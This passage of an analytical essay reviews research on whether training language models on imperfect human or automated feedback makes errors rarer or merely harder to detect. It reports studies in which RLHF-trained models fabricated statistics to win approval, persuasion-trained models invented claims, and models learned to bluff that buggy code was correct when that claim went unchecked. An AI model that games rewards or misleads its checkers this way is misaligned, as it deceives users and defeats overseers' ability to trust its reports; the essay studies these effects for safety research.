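Reinforcement learning may produce a similar pattern. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. By "verifiable" he means that everyone agrees on what a good solution is, and that the check takes seconds, works on many solutions at once, closely tracks real quality, and can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

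Training adjusts a model in a long series of small steps. A quick and accurate check allows more steps and makes each one more informative. A finished sudoku takes moments to check, but fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is good for people would take years. Wei therefore expects AI to have a "jagged edge", doing far better on tasks that are easy to verify. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, wrote in 2025 that verifiability is now the most predictive feature to look at.

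On this account, false claims in essays persist longer than mistakes in sudoku because training provides little information about them, and misleading people earns the model no reward. Wei points out that an answer key or a good set of test cases makes a slow check quick, and errors that training had left behind should then start to become less common.

Wei's own evidence is thin. He observes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most of these are easy to verify. But he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so there are few of them to compare with the easy ones. His law is also about how fast AI improves where checking is possible, so it doesn't settle whether work that nobody can check will stay as it is, get worse, or improve along with the rest.

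### Can a model learn more than its checker knows?

The hopeful view is that hidden errors will be fixed along with the rest. Suppose a model has to pass thousands of different checks. It could learn a separate trick for each one, or it could learn to get things right, which passes nearly all of them. If training tends to produce the general habit before the tricks, correcting the errors that checkers notice will also reduce the ones they miss. In the multitask formula, this is the case where γ is negative.

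Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran a well-known experiment at OpenAI that bears on this. They wanted to know what would happen when people supervise systems more capable than themselves, so they used a weak model to supervise a strong one. For each task they trained three models:

1. The *supervisor* is a small model that learns from correct answers. It then labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
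2. The *student* is a larger model that learns only from the supervisor's labels.
3. The *ceiling* is the same larger model, trained on correct answers instead.

They then calculated the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the ceiling 90% and the student 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied all its supervisor's mistakes would have a PGR of 0. To score above 0, it has to get some items right that the supervisor gets wrong, even though nobody corrected those labels.

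The models came from the same family as GPT-4, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. With plain training, the students almost always did better than their supervisors, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, all with two possible answers | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
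| Choosing the best move in chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Burns and colleagues improved some of these figures. On the language tasks, they changed the training to reinforce the student's confident predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

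The worst result was on predicting preferences, which is what a reward model does in RLHF. The "correct" answers in this task were people's own choices, so the experiment measured how well the student recovered human approval. Even a high PGR would not have shown that errors people miss were going away, which makes the poor result weaker evidence against spillover than it appears.

A more general problem with using PGR as evidence of spillover is that it compares the student with its supervisor, when the question is whether the student has improved on its own earlier performance on questions the supervisor gets wrong. A large model may have known many of the answers already. Burns and colleagues found that, on many of the language tasks, giving the largest models five worked examples in the prompt was competitive with training them.

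One of their side experiments does compare models before and after training. They trained models on the correct moves for easy chess puzzles, with difficulty ratings of at most 900 or 1200 depending on the run, and tested them on harder ones. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, they did about as well as before training or slightly worse. The gains did spill over to harder puzzles, but only to those somewhat harder than the training set.

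Researchers have since given a fairly consistent explanation of when students outdo their supervisors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor with 70% and end up with 75%, and attributes the gain to complementary knowledge, which is what the student already knows and the supervisor doesn't. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show mathematically, for a simple kind of model, that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and use its own earlier training for hard features that the teacher can't capture. Spillover should therefore be strongest where a model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't yet use it, and there is little reason to expect any where the knowledge is missing.

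A newer experiment at Anthropic shows how much the results depend on the setting. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a student with about eight times as many parameters as its supervisor. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a preference task, and the best of these recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then looked for better methods for five days and reached 97%. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score based on the correct answers, which is not possible for errors that no one can detect.

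One of the agents' methods had recovered 78% of the gap, but it then gained only 0.5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect the cause was their failure to draw out the larger model's knowledge, not a fundamental limit of the method. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that gains on small models will carry over to production.

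### Random and systematic mistakes by checkers

Spillover also depends on what kind of mistakes the checkers make. If they misjudge a certain kind of claim 30% of the time at random, most of a hundred ratings will almost certainly be correct, but if they all share a misconception about it, most will be wrong.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) give arguments for both sides in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, a paper proposing a new training method. Training tends to fit simple patterns before complicated ones. If the ratings are close enough to what people really want, the simplest rule that fits them may be to do what people want, with the raters' scattered mistakes as exceptions. But some mistakes also follow a simple rule. Raters who like to hear that they are right will consistently reward agreement, so a model that learns to agree with them will fit many ratings.

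Burns and colleagues tested this by varying the pattern of wrong labels while keeping their number the same. They first used simple supervisors whose predictions the students could reproduce exactly, because each supervisor used only some of the features available to its student. The students did hardly any better than these supervisors. When the same number of labels were wrong at random instead, the students became much more accurate than their training labels. Finally, they added random mistakes to the labels of one reproducible supervisor, and the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, because training had filtered out the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones.

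The amount of feedback also matters, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose raters are wrong about 10% of items, and their mistakes follow a pattern. One way to describe their ratings is "the correct answer, with these exceptions". Listing the exceptions takes about 0.47 bits per rating, the information content of a yes-or-no event with a 10% chance. Another is "whatever the raters would approve", which has no exceptions but requires a description of the raters' misconceptions, say 2,000 bits long. The second description becomes shorter once there are more than about 4,300 ratings (2,000 divided by 0.47). If the raters' mistakes were random, no pattern would predict them, and the second description would never be shorter.

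Training doesn't literally look for the shortest description, so the numbers are only an illustration. But Burns and colleagues saw something similar when the student was much larger than its supervisor. The student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes, well before it had finished one pass through the training data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, also advises against training a strong model for too long on weak labels.

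For a language model supervised by people, the description of the misconceptions might be much shorter than 2,000 bits, because the model has already learned from human writing, which includes people's misconceptions and the things they like to hear. If pointing the model to those misconceptions took only 100 bits, copying the raters would be favored after about 210 ratings. Burns and colleagues mention this existing knowledge as a reason why their results may be too optimistic. Their largest student models copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. But the students had not learned to imitate small models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting people.

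Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that are supposed to get true answers from a model without reliable labels on the task itself. Some used correct labels from a much easier task and others used no labels. In one test, a model had to judge whether public statements were true, but the statements also differed in political leaning. Most methods picked up the political leaning instead of the truth. In another, the methods got worse at telling a correct solution to a maths problem from an incorrect one when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them. No method did well reliably, and Canavan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies were too optimistic because truth was the most prominent feature of their data. These two tests used a fairly small model from 2024,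 so a stronger one might do better, but they show that correctness isn't always the easiest pattern for a model to find.

Raters' accuracy alone is therefore not enough to predict how their mistakes will affect the trained model. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) makes this point with a mathematical model in which supervisors whose errors are equally large and equally correlated can still produce students of very different quality, because only the part of the errors that passes to the student affects the result.

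The effect of a missed error depends on why the rater missed it. A tired rater who overlooks a wrong date is making a random mistake, and other ratings will probably outweigh it. A rater who never checks dates will approve right and wrong ones alike, so the ratings contain no information about which dates are correct. The model's accuracy on dates then depends on what it already knows and on habits it learns elsewhere, so training that fixes other errors could fix wrong dates too. But a preference for confident dates over admissions of doubt is systematic, so more ratings of the same kind will worsen any shift it causes toward errors raters cannot detect.

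### Where the three views make different predictions

A rise in the share of errors that are hard to notice is consistent with all three views, as the worked example showed. The table shows where their predictions differ for a model before and after training on feedback, given the same prompts and the same kind of checker.

| Measurement | Sorting | Displacement | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of missed errors | Falls slowly or stays the same | Rises | Falls by more than direct correction can explain |
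| False positive rate on items that both versions get wrong | Stays the same | Rises if wrong answers have become more convincing | Stays the same |
| Accuracy on work that nobody checks | Stays the same | Falls if the model has come to neglect such work | Rises |

Displacement doesn't have to change all three. A model might argue more persuasively for its wrong answers while being right just as often, which would raise the false positive rate without changing its accuracy on unchecked work. Or it might become less accurate on unchecked work without becoming any more persuasive.

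More than one of the views can also be true of the same model. If spillover removed ten obscure errors and displacement added ten others, the total would stay the same, as it would under sorting. Researchers could detect this by counting each kind of error separately, particularly if they distinguish matters on which raters share a bias from those raters don't check. Developers often change several things between versions of a model, so a rise in accuracy on unchecked work supports spillover only if it is larger than the rise in a model that had the same training without the feedback.

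## Does training on human feedback make wrong answers more convincing?

The most direct evidence comes from the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which human evaluators judged the output of two language models before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long passages and the other wrote programs. Both were small, with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

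In the reading task, QuALITY, the model chose between two possible answers to a question and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, APPS, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

The researchers trained the reading model with two different rewards and the programming model with one:

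- *Task-specific reward (reading).* A reward model learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. These people had no time limit.
- *General reward (reading).* A reward model learned from about 39,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, read answers from two models and pick the better one.
- *Programming reward.* A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had written 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so this imitated the way they checked.

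The programming reward imitated human evaluators fairly well. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, and the correlation between evaluators was only 0.63. True correctness predicted the verdicts less well, at 0.49.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. These evaluators had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per answer and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators in both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer.

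| Set-up | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. They used their full three minutes on the reading task with both models, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most evaluators still got worse (71%, 76% and 90% in the three set-ups). The rise is unlikely to be chance in the reading task (p = 0.003 with either reward), but with only ten programmers, the programming result barely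 meets the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.049).

These figures also let us calculate the number of missed errors, which matters more than any rate. Approved outputs are either correct or missed errors, and mistaken verdicts are either missed errors or correct outputs that people rejected. Adding the two totals therefore counts every missed error twice and every correct output once. If the number of correct outputs stays the same, missed errors rise by half the combined rise in approval and in the error rate. Per 100 outputs, that is about 11 more missed errors with the task-specific reward, 8 with the general reward and 14 in programming. Each point of improvement in correctness would lower these increases by half a point. On the same prompts, then, people missed more errors after training than before, as expected under displacement.

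### Same wrong answer, better argument

The false positive rates in the table cover only items that both versions got wrong. Each question in the reading task had only two possible answers, so when both versions were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer and differed only in their argument for it. Sorting therefore can't explain the 24-point rise in the false positive rate on this task.

The programming result is harder to interpret because a wrong program can contain several bugs. Suppose training removes a bug that makes the program crash but leaves a subtle one. The program is still wrong, so it stays in the comparison, but it is harder to reject. Some of the 18-point rise may well come from this kind of sorting within a single program.

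The examples from Wen and colleagues are mixed evidence for sorting. Evaluators often began by looking for code that would fail on unusual inputs, such as a reference to an item before the start of a list. The trained model made fewer of these errors, which fits sorting. But its programs were also harder to follow, with more complicated branching and fewer separate functions, so evaluators who couldn't understand the logic had to rely on their own tests. The untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first of those tests, while the trained model's could pass all of them, even though the evaluators' tests weren't used in training.

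In one pair of wrong programs, the untrained model's version passed 58% of the official tests and the trained model's only 33%. The evaluator rejected the first because its clear layout made a missing condition obvious. The evaluator wrote three tests for the second, saw it pass them all and wrongly judged it correct. Filtering out the errors that people can detect would not explain this result, because the trained model's program was worse as well as more convincing.

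In the reading task, both versions of the model made up evidence. The untrained model's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and evaluators noticed. On a question about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the untrained model defended the wrong answer with vague remarks about publishers having more money to invest. After training, it defended the same answer with quotations full of made-up statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The untrained model also sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. The trained model argued consistently for one answer, and the errors in its reasoning were harder to spot.

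Wen and colleagues then tried rewarding true correctness, using a subset of 160 questions for the human evaluation. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. The reading control is limited because the reward depended only on which answer the model picked. Training didn't reward the model for arguing well, and evaluators often found its arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure. The control therefore doesn't show what the model would have learned if an accurate judge had scored its arguments. The programming control is more informative, because the main change was that a program had to pass every test instead of the two easiest. Evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

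The team also tested a probe, a small program that reads a language model's internal activity for signs of a flawed output. A similar probe had been almost perfect on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. On the RLHF-trained model, it did little better than guessing. Detecting flaws that were deliberately trained into a model may therefore be weak evidence that a probe can detect the ones RLHF produces.

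### The reward model had not read the story

The reading result has a serious problem, described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025), a critique later presented at the ICLR 2026 conference. The three researchers had meant to build on the experiment and found the problem while rerunning its code.

During training, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story. It couldn't check the argument, so it could only reward it for sounding right. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer, because the code cut each story to its first 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it judged that about 88% no longer contained enough information to settle the question.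 When they ran the original code themselves, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the set-up with the general reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they went back to the cut stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories account for most of the gain. Even with the cut stories, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompts had already removed that part of the original result.

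This is good evidence that RLHF can teach a model to answer correctly when a correct answer is possible and the reward can distinguish it from a wrong one. It is weaker evidence about persuasion. The rerun covered only one of the three set-ups, and several things changed at once. For example, the new prompts included a warning that quotations would be checked against the story, which could have discouraged the model from inventing evidence. Most importantly, no people judged the repaired model's answers, so nobody knows whether its remaining wrong answers had become more convincing.

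Suppose the false positive rate had risen by as much as in the original experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2%, while wrong answers fell from 51 to 28 per 100. Evaluators would then miss about 20 errors per 100 answers instead of 24. Missed errors would fall unless the false positive rate reached 85%. A model can therefore become more persuasive when it is wrong and still leave people with fewer missed errors, if it is wrong much less often.

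Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate real raters, who are in a hurry and can't read a long text to verify every answer. They added that they had never prompted the model to deceive or rewarded it for deceiving, and that companies commonly cut long texts because many can't afford to train on them.

The reply is only partly convincing. Hurried raters do miss things, but the evaluators in this study, with three minutes and the passage on screen, rejected more than half of the untrained model's wrong answers. A rater can search the passage for a suspicious quotation, which a reward model can't do without the passage. The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model hadn't seen the full story either, but according to Chandna and colleagues they had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. Raters'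 haste also doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. Nobody has disputed that the evaluators approved more wrong answers, or that training improved the arguments for them. The experiment shows that this can happen when the model lacks the information to be right and the reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In an ordinary reading task, a developer would supply the text, so the experiment represents that case poorly. It better represents Waddington's question about Goebbels' diary, where the model may not have the fact and the rater won't look it up.

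The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

### Confident wording

Training on human feedback can make wrong answers more convincing in ordinary use only if raters prefer something that also hides errors, and confidence is a good candidate. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make several models write either assertively or cautiously while summarising news articles, describing products and answering how-to questions. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, marked the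 errors in each output, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves.

| Wording | Outputs that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Outputs that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Assertive outputs contained the most factual errors, and crowdworkers found the fewest in them. Even if every error they marked was real, they caught at most about 57% of the faulty outputs with cautious wording, 21% with no instruction and 9% with assertive wording. These percentages are rough because the researchers checked only some of the outputs and knew what the study was about. Cautious outputs also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

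The crowdworkers had little time to check each pair of outputs. They earned £0.60 per pair, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. But they were paying attention, because when the researchers slipped in an answer to a different prompt, they rated it lower than the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. They caught errors like this, which are visible on the page, but missed errors that they could only find by looking something up.

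Other crowdworkers, who rated overall quality, gave higher scores to more assertive outputs (correlation 0.68). So raters seem to reward the assertive wording that makes them overlook errors.

Whether RLHF makes models more assertive is less certain. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. But the two models differ in size, maker and training data, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

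*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares the same model before and after RLHF. Training raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On shopping tasks, it also raised the frequency of all four kinds of misleading language that the study counted: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). On political questions the increases were smaller, ranging from about 4% for paltering to nearly 10% for weasel words. Weasel words are vague, so training can favour styles other than confident assertion. The study counted misleading language but not the errors that checkers missed, so it supports only half of the argument for displacement.

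### Wrong answers in place of no answer

A model can also produce more errors that checkers miss when it starts answering questions that it used to refuse or answer with garbled text. A plausible wrong answer is often harder to detect than those failures, which anyone can see.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues sorted the replies of 32 models into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting a list. As developers made models larger and trained them to follow instructions, correct answers became more common, but incorrect ones did too, because the models avoided fewer questions. GPT-4 avoided almost none. The models also didn't reliably avoid the hardest questions, where they were most likely to be wrong.

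In a separate study, people judged the models' replies correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. At nearly every level of difficulty, they accepted a worrying number of wrong answers as correct. The exceptions were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check by comparing letters. People could tell which questions were hard, but they weren't more suspicious of the answers to them.

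Ratings could easily produce this pattern. In Hosking and colleagues' data, refusing a reasonable request lowered an output's quality score more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less. A model trained on such scores therefore scores higher by guessing than by declining. Some of its guesses will contain errors that raters don't notice, whereas they would have noticed a refusal.

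But human ratings can't be the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues compared nine pairs of models that differed only in this later training, and six of them came from the BLOOM family, whose developers fine-tuned on a large mixture of tasks without human ratings. Avoidance also fell in the BLOOM models. Much of the avoidance in models without this training was text that didn't answer the question, which few users would want back. The human study reported results by difficulty, not before and after training, so it can't show whether any given wrong answer became more convincing. Its newest models date from 2023.

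Knowing that errors are likely doesn't necessarily help people find them. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academic researchers evaluated answers from four chatbots over three rounds. They tended to give credit for length and number of references, even when the references were irrelevant. In the last round, the prompts contained false premises and the evaluators had a checklist for reporting errors. One prompt asked what had changed in a UNESCO charter on AI education that doesn't exist. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter but then listed changes to it, and none of the three evaluators reported the problem. With so few evaluators and no comparison before and after training, the study can't show how common such lapses are, but it suggests that they aren't limited to crowdworkers paid by the task.

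### Training for persuasion alone

RLHF normally rewards many things, and persuasiveness is at most one of them. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when persuasiveness is almost the only thing rewarded. They used records of criminal trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A language model played the prosecutor and had to argue from a fixed list of evidence. A second model played the juror and stated how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

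With a juror who started at 10%, training increased the average rise in the juror's belief from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller of the two main prosecutor models, and from 37 to 86 for the larger. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, though nobody had told the models to make things up. The behavior carried over to settings outside the training, where the model played an estate agent or a nutritionist. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not depend on whether the model used those methods or invented claims.

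This is displacement through new errors, but the individual inventions do not seem to have become subtler. Wei and colleagues showed invented claims to a given version of the prosecutor model and asked whether each was true. It recognised inventions from late in training more easily than those from the start. The models also became worse at recognising inventions as training went on, so some of the increase may be confusion rather than deceit. However, another AI model had picked out the inventions, so the sample would be missing any that were too subtle for it to detect.

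No people served as jurors, so the experiment did not measure human detection rates. The same AI model served as both juror and auditor. As an auditor it flagged more and more invented claims, but as a juror it became increasingly likely to convict. So a checker who could find an error when asked to look for it may still approve the work when asked a different question, such as whether the argument is persuasive or the answer is good.

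Teaching the prosecutor to recognise fabrications made it almost perfect at that task but barely changed how it argued. Deducting reward each time the auditor flagged a dishonest or coercive tactic was more effective, cutting the use of such tactics by more than half. The drop was mostly in coercion, and distortion of the facts was harder to remove.

### Paid raters and users

The feedback in these studies comes from paid raters and from users. Paid raters follow instructions, and developers can train them, test them and pay them for accuracy. Wen and colleagues, for example, dropped 10 of the 45 people they recruited for a reading task and 10 of their 20 programmers after a trial round. Users get no such instructions, training, tests or pay. According to Wen and colleagues, votes on sites like Chatbot Arena often come from untrained, anonymous people who may spend about a minute on each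 vote.

A user who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer, so a wrong one is hard to spot. But users know what they wanted, and they may find out later that the code crashed or the shop was closed. A vote cast right after reading doesn't reflect what they learn later. Users also have a stake in the conversation that paid raters lack, so flattery and agreement are more likely to sway them.

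Chandna and colleagues consider this difference important. They accept that optimising for users' feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead people, but they doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment reveals much about how far training on paid raters' judgements does the same. Evidence about one kind of feedback doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

The experiment included both sources of feedback. The general reward came from users' votes, and the task-specific one came from evaluators with unlimited time. The false positive rate rose by almost the same amount with each, 23.5 points with the general reward and 24.1 with the task-specific one. Neither reward model could see the story, so whatever care the evaluators had taken was of little use, and the similar results don't show that careful raters are no better than casual voters. The result with users' votes is still worrying,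 because those votes were about general chat, not passages from QuALITY, yet the arguments they encouraged misled paid evaluators who had the text in front of them and a bonus for being right.

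## Does rewarding what can be checked improve or worsen what cannot?

A confident tone has no effect on a program that runs tests. Wei's argument about verifiability suggests that AI will improve fastest where such a program can grade the work. But a program can confirm only some of what a model claims. Tests can show that code has a bug, for example, but not that it has none. Training on the claims a program can confirm might make a model more careful in general, or more likely to make claims that nobody can refute.

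### A choice between a bluff and an attempt

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, built an experiment around this choice. A small language model reads a short Python function and its specification, and decides whether the function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply a counterexample, an input that the function handles incorrectly. A checking program runs both the function and a version known to be correct on that input, and accepts the counterexample if the function fails or gives a different result. If the model answers "correct", nothing checks the answer. Half the functions are correct, and the researchers put a bug in each of the others with one small change.

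The model gets a reward of *b* for answering "correct", whether or not that is true. It gets *r* for a counterexample that the checking program accepts, and nothing for one that the program rejects. The researchers knew which functions were buggy, so they could also have checked the answer "correct". They left it unchecked so that each buggy function would represent one whose bug the tests miss.

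A model can therefore always earn the reward by bluffing that a buggy function is correct, which leaves the bug undetected. If it calls a correct function buggy, it gets no reward, because no valid counterexample exists and the checking program always catches the error.

On a buggy function, the model can bluff and earn *b* for certain, or attempt a counterexample. If its counterexamples work with probability *p*, an attempt earns *pr* on average. The training algorithm samples eight answers to the same prompt, compares each reward with the group's average, and makes the above-average answers more likely. If *k* of the eight answers bluff, the expected advantage over the group's average is

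(8 − *k*)/8 × (*b* − *pr*) for a bluff, and *k*/8 × (*pr* − *b*) for an attempt.

The sign depends only on whether *b* or *pr* is larger, whatever the value of *k*. Honesty, which here means calling buggy functions buggy, should therefore persist when *pr*/*b* is greater than 1.

Before this training, one of the code models produced working counterexamples 73.5% of the time, so *p* was 0.735. If *r* is 1, an attempt earns an average reward of 0.735, which is also the threshold for *b*. A reward of 0.6 for an unchecked "correct" should favour attempts, and a reward of 0.8 should favour bluffs.

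This comparison leaves out the functions that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer and earns *b*, while "buggy" earns nothing, so training makes the model say "correct" more often. Some of this change carries over to the buggy functions, because the model uses the same two verdicts for both. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest only when

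*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + κ.

Here *p̃* is the success rate of counterexamples, weighted towards functions on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ is the pull from the correct functions. On the code task, κ equals *s* × *W*ₒ/*W*ₜ. *W*ₒ measures how undecided the model is about the correct functions, and *W*ₜ measures how undecided it is about the buggy ones. *s* measures how strongly training on the correct functions changes the model's verdicts on the buggy ones.

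For the same code model, 1 + κ started at about 1.9 to 2.0, and *p̃* was 0.67. With *r* at 1, honesty would rise from the first step only if *b* were below about 0.35. As training continues, the model's eight answers to each correct function come to agree, so none of them beats the average and κ shrinks. If *b* is between 0.35 and 0.735, honesty should therefore fall at first and recover later, provided the model hasn't stopped attempting counterexamples by then.

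### What the payoffs did to missed errors

In the code experiments, the researchers kept *b* at 0.3 and varied *r*. The table gives errors for two models, a 3-billion-parameter coding model and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, on functions they had not been trained on.

| *pr*/*b* | Coding model: buggy functions called correct | Coding model: correct functions called buggy | Phi: buggy functions called correct | Phi: correct functions called buggy |
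|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34% | 20% | 35% | 26% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| 1.25 | 61% | 3% | 51% | 6% |
| 2 | 26% | 21% | 34% | 22% |
| 3 | 7% | 55% | 13% | 48% |

The row for 0.95 shows almost pure displacement. Missed errors roughly tripled, and the errors that the checking program could catch disappeared. A developer who looked only at the rewards would have found almost nothing wrong with either model, although the rewards no longer distinguished good functions from bad ones.

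After training at a ratio of 2, the coding model missed fewer errors than before training and raised about as many false alarms. Its "correct" verdicts, which were not checked, also became more reliable. On equal numbers of correct and buggy functions, about 70% of these verdicts were true before training, 75% after training at a ratio of 2, and 50% after training at 0.95. So rewarding a claim that can be checked can improve one that can't be checked, if the reward for the checked claim is large enough.

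The ratio can also be too large. At a ratio of 3, the models called about half of the correct functions buggy, because the strong push towards "buggy" carried over to them. Bottman and Oblomkov had calculated from the untrained models that this would start at a ratio of about 2.2. Missed errors were lowest at a ratio of 3, and the checking program would reject every false alarm, but few developers would want a reviewer that calls half of all correct code buggy.

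Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in bluffing. The tasks included deciding whether a statement followed from given rules, and solving school mathematics problems, where the guaranteed reward was for saying "I don't know". The code runs at a ratio of 1.25 came close to failing. The coding model's honesty fell to zero before rising, and both models ended training less honest than they started.

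Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also recovered, though none on code. On the logic task, a model can prove that a statement does *not* follow by listing everything that does, and a program can check the list. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs first shifted towards bluffing and then back towards honesty, ending between 68% and 85% honest. The checking program rewarded only valid lists, so the model got better at making them. Its success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the true ratio above 1.

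To confirm this, the researchers replaced the check with a lottery that rewarded the honest verdict at random, at the same average rate. All four lottery runs at 0.95 ended in bluffing. The average reward was the same at the start, so the four checked runs recovered because checking gave the model a reason to improve. Practice at producing evidence also made the model less inclined to make unsupported claims, which is a form of spillover. At 0.93 only one of two checked runs recovered in time, and at 0.80 none did.

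The order of training mattered too. On a harder version of the logic task, three runs at a ratio of 0.92 fell to between 4% and 15% honest, and none got back above 47%. The researchers then trained the same starting model with a reward only for valid proofs and lists before switching to the 0.92 ratio. In three runs, it stayed at least 67% honest. Models trained on the same final reward can therefore differ greatly in how many errors they make that the reward fails to detect.

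Models that had learned to bluff on the simpler logic task still represented the truth internally. From their internal activity, a probe fitted before training correctly identified which of two statements followed from the rules 92% to 99% of the time. That is more encouraging than the result of Wen and colleagues, whose probe did little better than guessing on an RLHF-trained model. But this probe had to recognise only one property in one kind of puzzle, and its original cutoff no longer worked, since the labels it produced matched the bluff on more than half of the relevant statements.

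These models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps. Each code experiment was run only once, and the code results place the threshold only between 0.95 and 2. The exact figures probably won't carry over to large models. The comparison between a sure reward and a risky one seems more general, because it follows from how the algorithm ranks answers. In ordinary training, nobody sets *b*. It is the average reward that raters or tests give to a false claim like "I have finished and everything works", so developers would have to find those false claims to measure it.

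The experiment also differs from Holmstrom and Milgrom's school example because it rewards the unchecked claim itself, whereas the school paid teachers nothing for unmeasured work. Much of what goes unchecked in real training is closer to the school's unmeasured work, because tests don't cover it.

### Security flaws in code that passes its tests

Software tests tend not to cover security. A program can do everything its users ask and still let an attacker in. If training on tests made models neglect whatever the tests don't cover, their code should become less secure as their test scores rise.

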